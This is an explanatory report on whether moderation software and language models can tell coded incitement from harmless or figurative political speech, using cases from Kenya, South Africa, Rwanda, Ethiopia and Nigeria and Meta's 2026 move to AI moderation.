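# Can moderation models judge incitement in coded political speech?

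## What incitement is and how moderation systems look for it

Content moderation is deciding which posts a platform leaves up and which it takes down. On the largest platforms, software does much of this work. Some of the posts it judges contain coded speech, words whose political meaning depends on shared history or current events that outsiders do not know.

The Swahili phrase *kuondoa madoadoa*, "removing the spots", is a laundry tip when posted under a photograph of a stained shirt, but in Kenya's Rift Valley a month before an election it can be a call to drive out the neighbours. Since 1992 people there have used *madoadoa* as a derogatory name for the Kikuyu, Kisii, Luo and other families who settled in the region after independence, according to *'Blemish or spot'* (2022), an explainer in the Kenyan daily The Star. The full phrase was common in the violence that killed more than a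 thousand people after the December 2007 election, according to *Convicting Linturi will be a Sisyphean task*, a commentary in Nation, another Kenyan paper. The Mozilla Foundation's *Disinformation on TikTok gaslights political tensions ahead of Kenya's 2022 elections* (2022) found TikTok videos that applied *madoadoa* to whole ethnic communities.

Knowing the history does not always settle what a speaker meant by the word. In January 2022 detectives arrested Senator Mithika Linturi for using it at a rally held by the deputy president in Eldoret, a Rift Valley town. He apologised and said he had not realised what his words might be taken to mean. Two legislators allied to the deputy president insisted that the word did not mean expelling anybody. A court in Naivasha later dropped the case after prosecutors failed to bring charges, as Shahidi News' *NCIC puts political bloggers on notice over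 propagating hate speech* (2022) reported. Kenyans disagreed even though they knew the speaker, the crowd and the place, while a moderation system often has only the text and perhaps a picture. The question is whether such a system can tell harmless uses of coded language from calls to violence, chiefly in Africa but also elsewhere outside the West.

### Incitement, hate speech, insult and threat

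Incitement occurs when a speaker urges or encourages an audience to commit violence, hostility or discrimination against a target. Whether a statement qualifies depends on its circumstances as well as its words.

Hate speech is an attack on people for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or religion, and it may or may not incite. Calling settlers stains is hate speech, and urging a crowd to remove them is also incitement. A person can also incite without hate speech, for instance by calling on supporters to burn down a rival party's office. International law has no agreed definition of hate speech, according to *Hate speech and incitement to hatred in the electoral context*, a guide by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) for its own staff. The guide divides hateful expression into three kinds: lawful expression that governments should answer with education or policy, expression they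 may restrict under strict conditions, and incitement to hatred, the most severe form, which they must prohibit.

An insult wounds or mocks but doesn't urge anyone to act. The UN guide lists insults to public authorities among the kinds of speech that states should never restrict. A threat announces harm to its target, and a veiled threat implies it. In ordinary usage, the person who makes a threat, or that person's friends, would carry it out, whereas an inciter wants others to act. Platform rules do not always separate threats from incitement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counts an intention, an aspiration or a call for violence as a threat, so its threat rule covers much incitement.

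Kenyan law treats incitement as one form of hate speech. The National Cohesion and Integration Act defines hate speech as "threatening, inciting, abusive or insulting" words or conduct meant to stir up ethnic hatred, as quoted in *Hatelex*, a 2022 lexicon by the commission that the Act created (NCIC). A Kenyan hate speech charge can therefore concern any of these four kinds of words or conduct.

### The legal test

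Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, requires states to prohibit by law "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This wording leaves out party politics. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) now reads the prohibition more broadly, to cover other grounds of discrimination recognised in international law, including political opinion. In Kenya, where party and ethnic loyalty overlap, many cases would be covered under either reading.

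The treaty gives no method for deciding when advocacy has become incitement. Some 45 experts tried to supply one after workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago, and in October 2012 they adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) reproduces. For speech that might be a crime, the experts proposed six factors:

- **Context:** the social and political situation at the time of the speech.
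- **Speaker:** the person's standing with the audience.
- **Intent:** whether the speaker meant to incite; negligence and recklessness do not suffice.
- **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the words were, and their style and arguments.
- **Extent:** how public the speech was, how widely it spread, and whether the audience could act on it.
- **Likelihood of harm:** whether the speech had a reasonable chance of causing action, and how soon; the harm need not have happened.

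The Rabat test is meant for judges, who can call witnesses, and the experts deliberately set its threshold high because the penalty may be criminal. Linturi's apology bears directly on intent. If a court believed that he did not know how the word would sound, his speech would not meet that threshold. A platform deciding whether to remove a video of the same rally is in a different position, because a crowd may act on the word whatever he meant by it, and removal is not a criminal penalty.

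### Meta's rule on veiled threats

As of mid-2026, Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy covers coded statements "where the method of violence is not clearly articulated" and the threat is "veiled or implicit". Meta removes such a post only if it combines a threat signal with a context signal.

A coded statement has a threat signal if it fits one of four descriptions. Its author shares it in a retaliatory context, or it refers to historical or fictional violence, or it acts as a threatening call to action, or it shows knowledge of something sensitive, such as a home address or a daily route, that could expose a person to violence. The context signal has three forms:

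- local context or expertise confirms that the statement "could lead to imminent violence";
- the target, or an authorised representative of the target, reports the post;
- the target is a child.

A post saying *kuondoa madoadoa* in Eldoret in an election year could meet the threat half of the rule in two ways, as an allusion to past violence and as a call to action. The post would still stay up unless someone with local knowledge confirmed the danger or someone speaking for the target complained.

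Two of the Rabat factors have no direct place in this scheme. Meta described its approach in *Case on a veiled threat based on religious beliefs*, an early reply to the Oversight Board, the body of outside experts it set up to review its decisions. Meta said it did not directly use the speaker's identity or the post's full audience to decide whether something was a veiled threat. The current policy page does not list either as a signal.

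Only specialised teams, not ordinary moderators, can apply the rule, according to Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), another reply to the Board. These teams receive escalated posts and gather context from people inside and outside the company. Meta gives the example of a post saying that somebody "will pay for what they have done, I know where to find you". Before deciding, the team would consider the whole post and what it could find out about the poster and the target. A local NGO may speak for the target, as may a member of Meta's Trusted Partner network of NGOs, humanitarian agencies and researchers in 113 countries. A report from the network counted towards the context signal in the Oversight Board decision that prompted Meta's reply, also titled *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*.

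The police can also supply context, and relying on them has led Meta to remove a post that the Oversight Board later said should have stayed up. The Board's *UK drill music* (2022) reports that Meta named law enforcement agencies, local NGOs, its own public policy team and other local experts as sources for what it then called the secondary signal. In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a track in drill, a style of rap in which boasts about violence are a convention. Meta removed a 21-second clip as a veiled threat, relying on what the police had told it about gang killings. The Board agreed that the lyrics alluded to a 2017 shooting but found too little evidence of a credible threat, and it reversed the removal. Meta had also misread the slang, taking "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". Meta therefore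 thought the song was milder than it was, but still removed the clip because of what the police had said. Its software for finding copies of banned videos then removed the clip another 112 times.

The 2022 wording also accepted local confirmation that a statement "could be threatening", but the current wording requires that the statement could lead to imminent violence.

### Four kinds of system

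Four kinds of software, used alone or in combination, select which of millions of posts specialists see. The four kinds differ most in how facts about a place like Eldoret get into them.

A slur list is a platform's list of banned words. Software compares each new post with the list and, on a match, removes the post or sends it to a reviewer. Meta bans slurs worldwide but decides market by market which words count, according to the Oversight Board's *South Africa Slurs* (2022). Regional and policy teams study how people use a word, judge whether it attacks a protected group, and add it to the list if it does. Updating the list takes a single edit, but someone has to notice that it is needed. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the political label *tugeges* came into wide use during Kenya's 2022 election. Meta listed it in January 2024 and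 removed it in July 2025, after the Board had started asking questions. How often Meta audits its lists depends on the staff and regional expertise it has available.

A slur list enforces a hate speech rule, not an incitement rule, and it matches words regardless of who wrote the post or why. Depending on whether the list included *madoadoa*, it would catch both the laundry tip and the call to expel people, or neither. NCIC based its lexicon, which includes *madoadoa*, on four focus group discussions with 187 people and a survey of 523. NCIC's chairman cautions in the foreword that people may use the listed terms innocently, that neutral words may become hateful, and that the list will need regular updating. The commission expects some speakers to stop using a word once it has been published.

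A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give a post a category or a score. Annotators mark each post in a collection, for instance as hate speech or not, and training adjusts the model until its output matches those marks as often as possible. The model then scores each new post, say 0.83 out of 1, and the platform chooses the cut-offs. It might remove everything above 0.95, send the band below that to human reviewers, and leave the rest alone. Using scores to decide what people look at first is called triage. Meta told the Board that it can set its automated detection either to remove posts or to queue them for review.

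A classifier's information about Kenya comes mainly from its training posts and the judgement of the people who labelled them. If every *madoadoa* in the training set came from an election rally, the laundry tip will probably score high. The rally post will probably score low if the annotators did not know the word's political sense. To update the model, a team has to find new posts, pay people to label them and train it again. Moving a cut-off is much quicker, but it only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing another.

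A guard model is a language model specialised in judging whether text breaks safety rules. Developers take a general language model and train it further on many texts paired with verdicts, sorted into categories such as violence or hate. The model receives a text along with descriptions of the categories, and returns whether the text is safe or unsafe and which category it falls under. Developers built many guard models to screen chatbot conversations, which differ considerably from Kenyan campaign posts. Most of a guard model's information about Kenyan politics comes from the general text in its original training, which stops at a cut-off date. The later examples mainly teach it the categories. Neither set of training text includes a slur that appeared last month. Updating the model means further training, although some guard models also accept edited category descriptions.

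The last kind is a general language model that works from a written policy. The operator puts plain-language rules and the post into one prompt and asks for a verdict, often with reasons. The model's background knowledge of Kenya again comes from general training text with a cut-off date, but the operator can add to the prompt a glossary entry for *madoadoa*, a past ruling on the same phrase or a note on last week's clashes. When software finds and attaches such documents automatically, the technique is called retrieval. The operator can update the rules or the added documents by editing text, so a policy officer in Nairobi could add a line on a new nickname and it would apply to the next post.

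An operator could write all six Rabat factors or Meta's two signals into such a policy, but that does not supply the facts needed to apply them. An instruction to consider the speaker's standing is of little use when the model has received two words and no name, and Meta's context signal requires confirmation from local context or expertise. A written policy therefore shifts the main constraint from training data to gathering these facts.

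### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score all four kinds of system the same way. They collect posts, have people decide which ones break the rule, and compare those decisions with the system's flags.

Suppose ten posts contain the word *madoadoa*. Four urge readers to drive settlers out. Two insult settlers by calling them stains but don't call for any action. The other four are a laundry tip, a news report on the Linturi case, a history lesson and a remark about a spotted goat. Only the first four break the rule against incitement. The system flags five posts, made up of three of the four calls to expel settlers and both insults.

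Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule, here three out of five, or 60%. The two sneers are over-removal, speech that this rule allows and the system would take down. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags, here three out of four, or 75%. The call it missed is under-removal. F1 combines the two in one score, as twice their product divided by their sum:

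F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

A slur list that flagged all ten posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 40%, for an F1 of about 0.57. Precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than four posts in ten are incitement. F1 also counts false positives and false negatives equally, although deleting a joke and missing a call to violence rarely do the same harm.

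If the rule were against hate speech instead, the two sneers among the ten posts would break it, and so would the four calls to expel, which attack people for their ethnicity. The same five flags would then all be correct, so precision would be 100%, recall would be five out of six, and F1 would be about 0.91. The system would still miss one call to violence in four. Most published tests of moderation models measure hate speech, so readers will usually see this kind of score.

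## What a reader must know to judge a struggle song, a political label or a veiled threat

Kenyans who knew what *madoadoa* had meant in 2007 still disagreed about what Senator Linturi meant by it. South Africans have had a similar dispute over a song since 2010, and judges on both sides have given written reasons.

### "Shoot the Boer" in court

*Dubul' ibhunu* ("shoot the Boer") is a struggle song from the movement against apartheid, the system of white-minority rule that ended in 1994. *Boer* is Afrikaans for farmer and also a name for Afrikaners, the descendants of mostly Dutch, French and German settlers, who ran the apartheid state. In the version printed in the Equality Court's *Afri Forum v. Malema* (2011), the singer asks his mother to let him shoot the Boer and describes the enemy as dogs who rape. Judge Lamont found the song's history hard to trace because singers change the words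 to suit the occasion. He thought a recording by Collins Chabane, who set the song to music, sounded like a lullaby or a hymn.

In March 2010 Julius Malema, then leader of the youth wing of the ruling African National Congress (ANC), performed the song differently at four events, as a staccato chant with his arm held out like a gun. AfriForum, a lobby group for Afrikaans speakers, took him to the Equality Court, which hears discrimination and hate speech complaints. By then newspapers had printed translations of the song and linked it to another chant, "Kill the farmer, kill the Boer". An earlier youth leader, Peter Mokaba, had made that chant famous, and South Africa's Human Rights Commission had found it to be hate speech. The ANC protested that Malema had not sung Mokaba's chant. English speakers now call both "Kill the Boer".

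Both sides agreed, and Lamont accepted, that the first singers had mainly meant "destroy the regime". He thought they had also meant the words literally, since shooting the people who enforced apartheid was how the regime would fall. The regime had fallen by 2010, but Malema argued that it lived on in people who kept the benefits it had given them. Lamont concluded that these people were, broadly, white Afrikaners. Because reporters attended the rallies, he treated the whole nation as the audience. He held that if one section of society reasonably took the song to mean "shoot the Boer", that meaning counted, regardless of what Malema intended or how his supporters understood it.

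Nobody had complained about the song before the newspapers translated it. Lamont held that the translation gave the words a new primary meaning for Afrikaners, and that Malema knew this when he kept singing it. He found no evidence that the song had caused anyone physical harm, but he ruled that it was hate speech and barred Malema and the ANC from singing it.

Malema had also sung "Kiss the Boer". Lamont called this a code because everyone in the crowd knew that "kill" was off limits, and "kiss" sounds close enough to bring it to mind. Malema later testified that he had chosen the word to offend white racists who could not bear the thought of a black person kissing a white one.

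The 2011 ruling never had a full appeal because the parties settled in November 2012. AfriForum gave up its court order, and Malema and the ANC promised to encourage restraint among their supporters. Malema founded his own party, the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), in 2013. In 2020 AfriForum complained again that he had sung the song, on seven occasions since 2016.

The law changed between the two cases. Under the old statute, words that showed a clear intention to hurt counted as hate speech. The Constitutional Court removed that ground in *Qwelane* (2021), and words must now show a clear intention to harm or to incite harm, and also to promote hatred. A South African ruling on hate speech is now much closer to a ruling on incitement. In the Equality Court's *Afriforum v Economic Freedom Fighters and Others* (2022), Judge Molahlehi gave this change in the law as his reason for not following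 Lamont.

Much of the 2022 hearing was about whether the song leads to murder. AfriForum's main witness was its own head of policy, Ernst Roets, who had written a book on attacks on farmers. He knew of one killer who had testified that the song moved him to kill, and he accepted that only 2% of farm murders had a political or racial motive. A veterinary surgeon blamed the song for an attack on him, but the attack happened in 2008, five years before the EFF existed. Another witness linked farm fires to a second song, about burning Boers, which an EFF politician had sung about three hours' drive away. The witness conceded that the fires had probably started for other reasons.

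Liz Gunner, a scholar of African song, testified for the EFF that South Africans argue about politics in songs that nobody takes literally. At one EFF event the crowd sang that Malema was wielding a stick and that a beating was coming, meaning that the party would defeat President Zuma's government. Molahlehi found that a reasonable listener would not hear hate speech in *Dubul' ibhunu* and left the argument to politicians. He gave no reasons for holding that the lyrics did not target anyone on a ground such as ethnicity.

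The appeal judges gave more. In the Supreme Court of Appeal's *AfriForum v Economic Freedom Fighters and Others* (2024), five judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" would take Malema to mean. AfriForum's counsel had already conceded that other people could sing the song in other circumstances without committing hate speech, so the judges ruled only on Malema's performances, along with the song about burning Boers. Someone who had just the lyrics would need several further facts to reach their reading:

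- *Ibhunu* could stand for a system. Malema testified that township residents used to run from black policemen shouting that the "Boers" were coming.
- South Africans have used songs as political protest for at least a century, and the mimed gun is part of the performance.
- The singer led a registered party that campaigned to take land without compensation, and he was known for provocation.
- He had mostly sung it at the party's own celebrations, such as a birthday and a manifesto launch.
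- He had not written it. The judges contrasted a case about a student's T-shirt that bore the words "kill all whites", with a barely visible "s" before "kill", where no history softened the message.

AfriForum argued that the statute requires only that people *could* reasonably take the words as incitement, and that some clearly did. The judges replied that the target group's perception is not the test.

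The weakest part of the judgment concerns Senekal, a farming town where Malema led the song in October 2020 during protests over the murder of a young farm manager. The judges called the gathering highly charged and mentioned a suggestion that provocateurs were present, but found no reason to treat this performance differently from the one at the party's birthday. Two of the Rabat factors, the situation at the time and the likelihood of harm, seem to require a closer analysis of the Senekal performance.

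On 27 March 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had no reasonable prospects of success (Qodashe, 2025, *ConCourt dismisses AfriForum's application for leave to appeal 'Kill the boer' ruling*). South Africa's highest court has therefore never given its own view of the song. Professor Balthazar, a legal commentator, called the refusal "astonishing" (Legalbrief, 2025, *SA hate speech ruling offers sound legal guidance*).

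### Words that context did not rescue

Malema lost a later case in August 2025, when the Equality Court in Cape Town found him and the EFF guilty of hate speech for remarks he had made at a party meeting in the Western Cape in 2022, according to *Malema and the EFF guilty of hate speech* (2025), a statement by AfriForum, which had organised complaints about the remarks. Speaking about a white man who had assaulted an EFF member outside a school, he told his audience never to be afraid to kill and described killing as part of revolution. The speaker, the party and the politics were the same as in the song case, but these were his own words about a recent fight, and there was no tradition of performance to suggest anything other than their plain meaning.

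Context matters even less for some words. In October 2026 South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld an order that a businessman pay 500,000 rand for repeatedly using the k-word, the country's gravest racial slur, in conversation with another white man. According to allAfrica's *Private Conversation Is No Shield for Racist Language Such As the K-Word* (2026), the judges held that the word is inherently hateful whatever the circumstances of the conversation. The case concerned only hate speech, since nobody had suggested that the businessman was urging his companion to do anything.

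Malema has maintained that the chant is figurative. *'We never called for literal killing'* (Goni, 2026) reports that he told supporters at an EFF rally in Soweto on 31 October 2026, days before local elections, that the party had never called for the literal killing of human beings and that farm killings must stop. A reader judging a clip of the chant from after that date can consider this statement, which was not available to the appeal judges.

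### What the public and Washington make of the song

Most South Africans disagree with the appeal judges. In April 2025 the pollsters Victory Research telephoned 805 adults for the Social Research Foundation, which gives a margin of error of 5% in its *South Africans' Positions On The 'Kill The Boer' Song* (2025). Interviewers offered three positions, which The Common Sense's *Saffas Not Fans of “Kill the Boer”* (2025) prints in full:

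- The song is clearly hate speech because it "calls for direct physical harm" against white Afrikaans farmers, and the state should ban it. 57% chose this.
- Singing it today is irresponsible, but it is not hate speech and should stay legal. 18% chose this.
- It is a harmless old struggle song that singers do not mean literally. 22% chose this.

Half of black respondents chose the first position, against 85% of white respondents.

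The wording weakens the result, because the hate speech option also states that white farmers "are being murdered in disproportionate numbers". Anyone who chose it also had to accept a disputed claim about crime and a ban.

In *Public perceptions on Kill the Boer*, Gareth van Onselen (2025), who runs Victory Research, reports that 80% of respondents had heard of the song and that 53% of those called it hate speech. For the whole sample to reach 57%, around seven in ten of the people who had not heard of it must have called it that. That group numbered only about 160, and what they knew of the song came from the questionnaire. Still, the difference is what one would expect if people who don't know the song's history fall back on its literal words.

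People who had heard of the song disagreed about what Malema meant by it. Only 22% believed that he literally wanted people to kill white farmers, while most of the others thought he was celebrating an old song, provoking people or protesting about land policy. Many of them must therefore have called the song hate speech without believing that he wanted anyone dead. The gap between these two views was widest in his own party, where 57% called the song hate speech and 2% believed he meant it literally.

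The US government has sided with the literal reading of the song. The State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* stated that the EFF had encouraged attacks on Afrikaner farmers, partly by reviving the song, and the South African government rejected the whole report. President Trump showed President Ramaphosa clips of the chant in the White House in May 2025 to support his unfounded claim of a white genocide, according to Africanews (2026). In March 2026 the new US ambassador, Brent Bozell, told business leaders, "I don't care what your courts say, it's hate speech." South Africa formally protested, and Bozell then said that this was his personal view and that many South Africans shared it. The survey supports his claim about South African opinion, but neither he nor the State Department offered evidence about the song that the courts had not already heard.

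### Bikindi's songs and his loudspeaker

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda distinguished hateful songs from incitement in the case of Simon Bikindi, a well-known Hutu singer. The extremist radio station RTLM broadcast his songs during the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi. One of them, *Nanga Abahutu* ("I hate the Hutu"), expresses hatred of Hutu who have forgotten their identity and side with the Tutsi. A reader who knows only the literal meaning of the title might take the song for an attack on Hutu people in general.

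In December 2008 the tribunal found that Bikindi had written his songs to spread anti-Tutsi propaganda and encourage ethnic hatred, and that others had used them in 1994 in a campaign that urged people to attack and kill Tutsi. It did not convict him for the songs, because he had composed them before 1994 and the judges were not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that he had written them to incite killing or had arranged for them to be broadcast.

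The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda sentenced the singer Simon Bikindi to 15 years for direct and public incitement to commit genocide. In late June 1994, travelling in a convoy with militiamen on a road in the north-west of Rwanda, he used a loudspeaker to tell Hutu residents to exterminate the remaining Tutsi. On the way back he asked whether they had done it. The Appeals Chamber upheld the conviction and sentence in 2010.

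As this report uses the terms, the songs were hate speech and the roadside speech was incitement. The tribunal was deciding whether to imprison the composer, so it asked what he had intended and done. Anyone deciding in April 1994 whether the radio should keep playing the songs would have needed to know how the broadcasters were using them, and when they were composed would hardly have mattered.

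### Who the Woyane are

A label can be harder to judge than a song because its meaning depends on which side the writer is on. In 1943 peasants in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, rose against Emperor Haile Selassie's government in a revolt known as the Woyane. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), founded in 1975, used the word in its name in Tigrinya, the regional language. For many Tigrayans the word still stands for resistance and pride.

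The TPLF went on to dominate the coalition that governed Ethiopia from 1991 to 2018. Its opponents, many of them writing in Amharic, used *Woyane* as an insult for the party and the government, and some came to use it for Tigrayans in general. Eritrean officials have also long used the word as the name of an enemy. Eritrea fought a border war with the TPLF-led government from 1998 to 2000, and its soldiers fought in Tigray again in the war of 2020 to 2022.

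Software that identifies the language of a post will not distinguish these uses, because Tigrinya is also the most widely spoken language in Eritrea. A Tigrayan and an Eritrean could write the same sentence, one in praise and the other in contempt.

The invented post "It is time to finish the Woyane" could be read in at least three ways. In 2017 an opposition supporter might have meant an end to the TPLF's hold on government. In November 2020 a supporter of the federal army might have meant its military defeat. In a town where Tigrayan families lived among hostile neighbours, a reader might have taken it as a call to drive them out or kill them. A moderator would need to know the date, the writer's side and whom the readers would see as Woyane. Only the third reading is incitement against an ethnic group, and it is the only one that clearly counts as hate speech.

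Even a reader who knows all of that may not be able to tell what a writer meant. The writer can always reply that he meant the party and not the people, just as Malema said that *ibhunu* meant a system. When a party draws nearly all its support from one ethnic group, the facts don't settle whether to believe him. Kenya's *tugeges* is a label of the same sort.

### Buhari and the language they understand

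On 1 June 2021 President Muhammadu Buhari of Nigeria posted on Twitter that many of those "misbehaving today" were too young to know what the country had lost in its civil war. He said that those who had spent 30 months in the field would treat them "in the language they understand". A reader who knows nothing about Nigeria would take this as an old man scolding the young.

Nigerians knew that the civil war had begun in 1967, when the mainly Igbo south-east seceded as Biafra, and that it had lasted 30 months. Estimates of the dead range from one to three million, most of them civilians who starved under a federal blockade. Buhari had fought as an officer on the federal side, and he commanded the armed forces when he posted. He posted after a meeting about arson attacks on electoral commission offices, while officials were blaming a new Biafran separatist movement for violence in the south-east.

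A reader who knows those facts can see "the language they understand" as a veiled threat. People who knew the facts still disagreed about whom the post threatened, because the word "them" was ambiguous. His government presented the post as a warning to arsonists and insurgents, whom any state may lawfully stop by force. Many Igbo took it to mean that the army would do to them what it had done to their grandparents.

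Buhari's post was mainly a threat, because he could order the violence himself. It could also have incited soldiers and policemen in the south-east, who might have taken it as permission. The two platforms that acted applied different rules. Twitter deleted the post on 2 June for abusive behaviour and restricted the account for 12 hours, while Facebook removed the same words as incitement to violence. Under Meta's present policy, the reference to past violence would count as a threat signal. The context signal would be harder to obtain, partly because it is unclear who could report the post as the authorised representative of tens of millions of Igbo.

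On 4 June the government suspended Twitter throughout Nigeria, and the ban lasted seven months. The information minister, Lai Mohammed, accused the company of double standards for leaving up posts by the separatist leader Nnamdi Kanu. He said the ban was over Twitter's role in activities that threatened the country's existence, not the deleted post. In July 2022 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled the ban unlawful.

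### Missing facts and informed disputes

One can find out what kind of difficulty a post presents by giving all its readers the same facts and seeing whether they come to agree. If they do, the difficulty was only that some of them lacked a fact. Readers of the laundry tip with *madoadoa* agree once they see the stained shirt. The title *Nanga Abahutu* is a similar case, since nobody who knows the whole song thinks that Bikindi was inciting people against the Hutu.

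Judge Lamont and the appeal judges agreed on what *Dubul' ibhunu* had meant under apartheid, who was singing it and what he did with his arm. They disagreed because Lamont asked what Afrikaners would reasonably hear, while the appeal judges asked what a well-informed South African would hear, and because the statute had changed in between. Another expert on struggle songs would not have settled the disagreement, because someone has to decide whose understanding of the song counts.

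The dispute over Buhari's post is different because only he knew whom he meant by "them". A moderator can quickly look up Biafra, but that won't settle the question. The moderator can still judge how soldiers and Igbo readers were likely to take the post, which is more useful for deciding whether a post is dangerous.

| Words | Literal reading | Missing fact | Competing readings among people who know it |
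|---|---|---|---|
| *Dubul' ibhunu* ("Shoot the Boer") | A call to shoot Afrikaners or farmers | *Ibhunu* stood for the apartheid state, and protest singers mime shooting | Political metaphor, or a threat to Afrikaners now that the state in question has gone |
| "Kiss the Boer" | Affection | "Kill the Boer" had been found to be hate speech | A code for "kill", or a taunt aimed at white racists |
| *Nanga Abahutu* ("I hate the Hutu") | Hatred of Hutu | The singer is a Hutu attacking Hutu who side with the Tutsi | Little dispute that it is anti-Tutsi; whether it incites depends on who plays it and when |
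| *Woyane* | A revolt of 1943, or the TPLF | The writer's side, the date and the place | The party, its army or all Tigrayans |
| "In the language they understand" | A scolding | The Biafra war, and Buhari's part in it | A warning to arsonists, or a threat to the Igbo |

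## Four views on who should judge coded political speech

South African judges took more than four years to resolve AfriForum's second complaint about one song. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items every quarter, so no platform can judge coded speech the way a court does.

There are four main views on who or what should judge coded political speech. Meta holds that large language models can now do it. Many of its critics say that only people with local knowledge can. Others think a model can do it if someone gives it the local context. Still others would let a model sort posts but not make the final decision, because the evidence of incitement lies outside the post and wrongful removal silences political speech. Few people hold only one of these views, and Meta's own position combines parts of several.

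### Language models can now do it

For years Meta used classifiers and paid contract reviewers from firms such as Accenture. On 19 March 2026 it announced that it would reduce its use of contractors and rely more on what it called advanced AI systems. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these as tools built on large language models. In the announcement Meta (2026) said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words". WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported a narrower claim from 2025, when Meta said it saw language models "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas".

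There is good reason to expect a general language model to recognise slogans that a classifier misses. A classifier learns from labelled posts, and a slogan may appear in only a handful of them. A general model learns without labels, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. That text probably includes Kenyan news reports in which *madoadoa* appears near "Kikuyu", "evict" and "2007", and a model that predicts such reports well has learned the connection.

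The reports don't have to be in Swahili. Kenyan newspapers and NCIC's lexicon explain the phrase in English, and a model trained on both languages can apply what it learned from the English articles to a Swahili post. A classifier differs from such a model in degree, because many classifiers also start from a pretrained language model. But that model is usually much smaller, and the classifier returns a score without explaining which meaning of the word it used.

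A general model should therefore do best on phrases that reporters and judges have written about. If a speaker coins a nickname at a rally and supporters repeat it in voice messages, there may be no text about it for months. A model whose training text ended in 2021 would have had little chance of understanding *tugeges*, which spread during the 2022 election. Web search helps once a newspaper has reported on the word. A model can also rely too heavily on a phrase's famous meaning and flag the remark about the spotted goat.

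Supporters of this view can also point to the weaknesses of the old system. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) agreed that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, spare reviewers from horrible material and improve moderation in languages with little digital text. They also wrote that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language".

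### Meta's figures and the dispute over them

The 98% figure is a share of internet users, but the co-chairs misreported it as a share of the languages spoken online. A small fraction of the world's some 7,000 languages would be enough to reach 98% of internet users. A Kenyan who speaks Luo at home and Swahili in town might count as covered because of the Swahili, though Meta did not say how it counted. About six billion people are online, so the remaining 2% is roughly 120 million people.

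The results Meta published in March concern other kinds of content. Its systems stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and user reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. In a fuller account, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta repeated the claim about code words and cultural nuance, using the example of a fake website that imitated a sporting goods shop. Neither document gives results for hate speech or incitement, or breaks results down by language.

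One of the March examples does resemble the problem of judging coded speech such as *madoadoa*, because both require combining facts that look harmless alone. A system detected that someone had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile, which together pointed to a stolen account. But Meta already holds the login records, and it has no comparable record of who was in the crowd at Eldoret.

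Meta also mentions coded language for drug sales. Such codes are easier to judge, because once a moderator has worked out that buyers and sellers use a word to mean cocaine, few people will dispute it. But people who know exactly what *Woyane* refers to still argue about whom a given writer meant.

By mid-2026, Meta's tests showed language models making 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and finding 10% more violations, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Both figures are averages across content policies, so they don't measure performance on hate speech or incitement specifically. They are also relative, and Meta's statement did not give the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers catch 60 of every 100 violations, for example, the models would catch 66.

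It also matters who decides what counts as a mistake. Before deployment, Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and developers trained the models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise. In the drill case, Meta's staff misread the slang for "gun" and "shot". A model trained to match such decisions could make the same mistake, and Meta's comparison would count it as correct.

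Meta also publishes a global error figure. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. Meta calls this enforcement precision, but precision usually means the share of removals that were right. Nearly all posts are things like holiday pictures that no moderation system would remove, so Meta's figure could be tiny even if a large share of its removals were wrong. With 200 billion posts in a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million. The report does not break the figure down by language. European law requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy indicators for each official EU language, so the requirement covers English, French and Portuguese but not Swahili, Amharic or Hausa.

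Meta has also begun to use AI to estimate how much rule-breaking content people see, and its next reports will reflect this. If similar models remove content and make these estimates, a coded phrase that they do not recognise will be neither removed nor counted.

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had already taken over about half the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and was meant to help pay for Meta's AI spending, but Meta denied that cost was the motive. One insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation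 rollout is too fast*.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarised further complaints from staff that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026. Employees said that the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. One employee had tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found they no longer existed. Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures, which it said came from its latest tests, although they matched those it had given in June. It added that users can appeal and that claims of political bias in enforcement were baseless. The statement did not address the complaint about languages.

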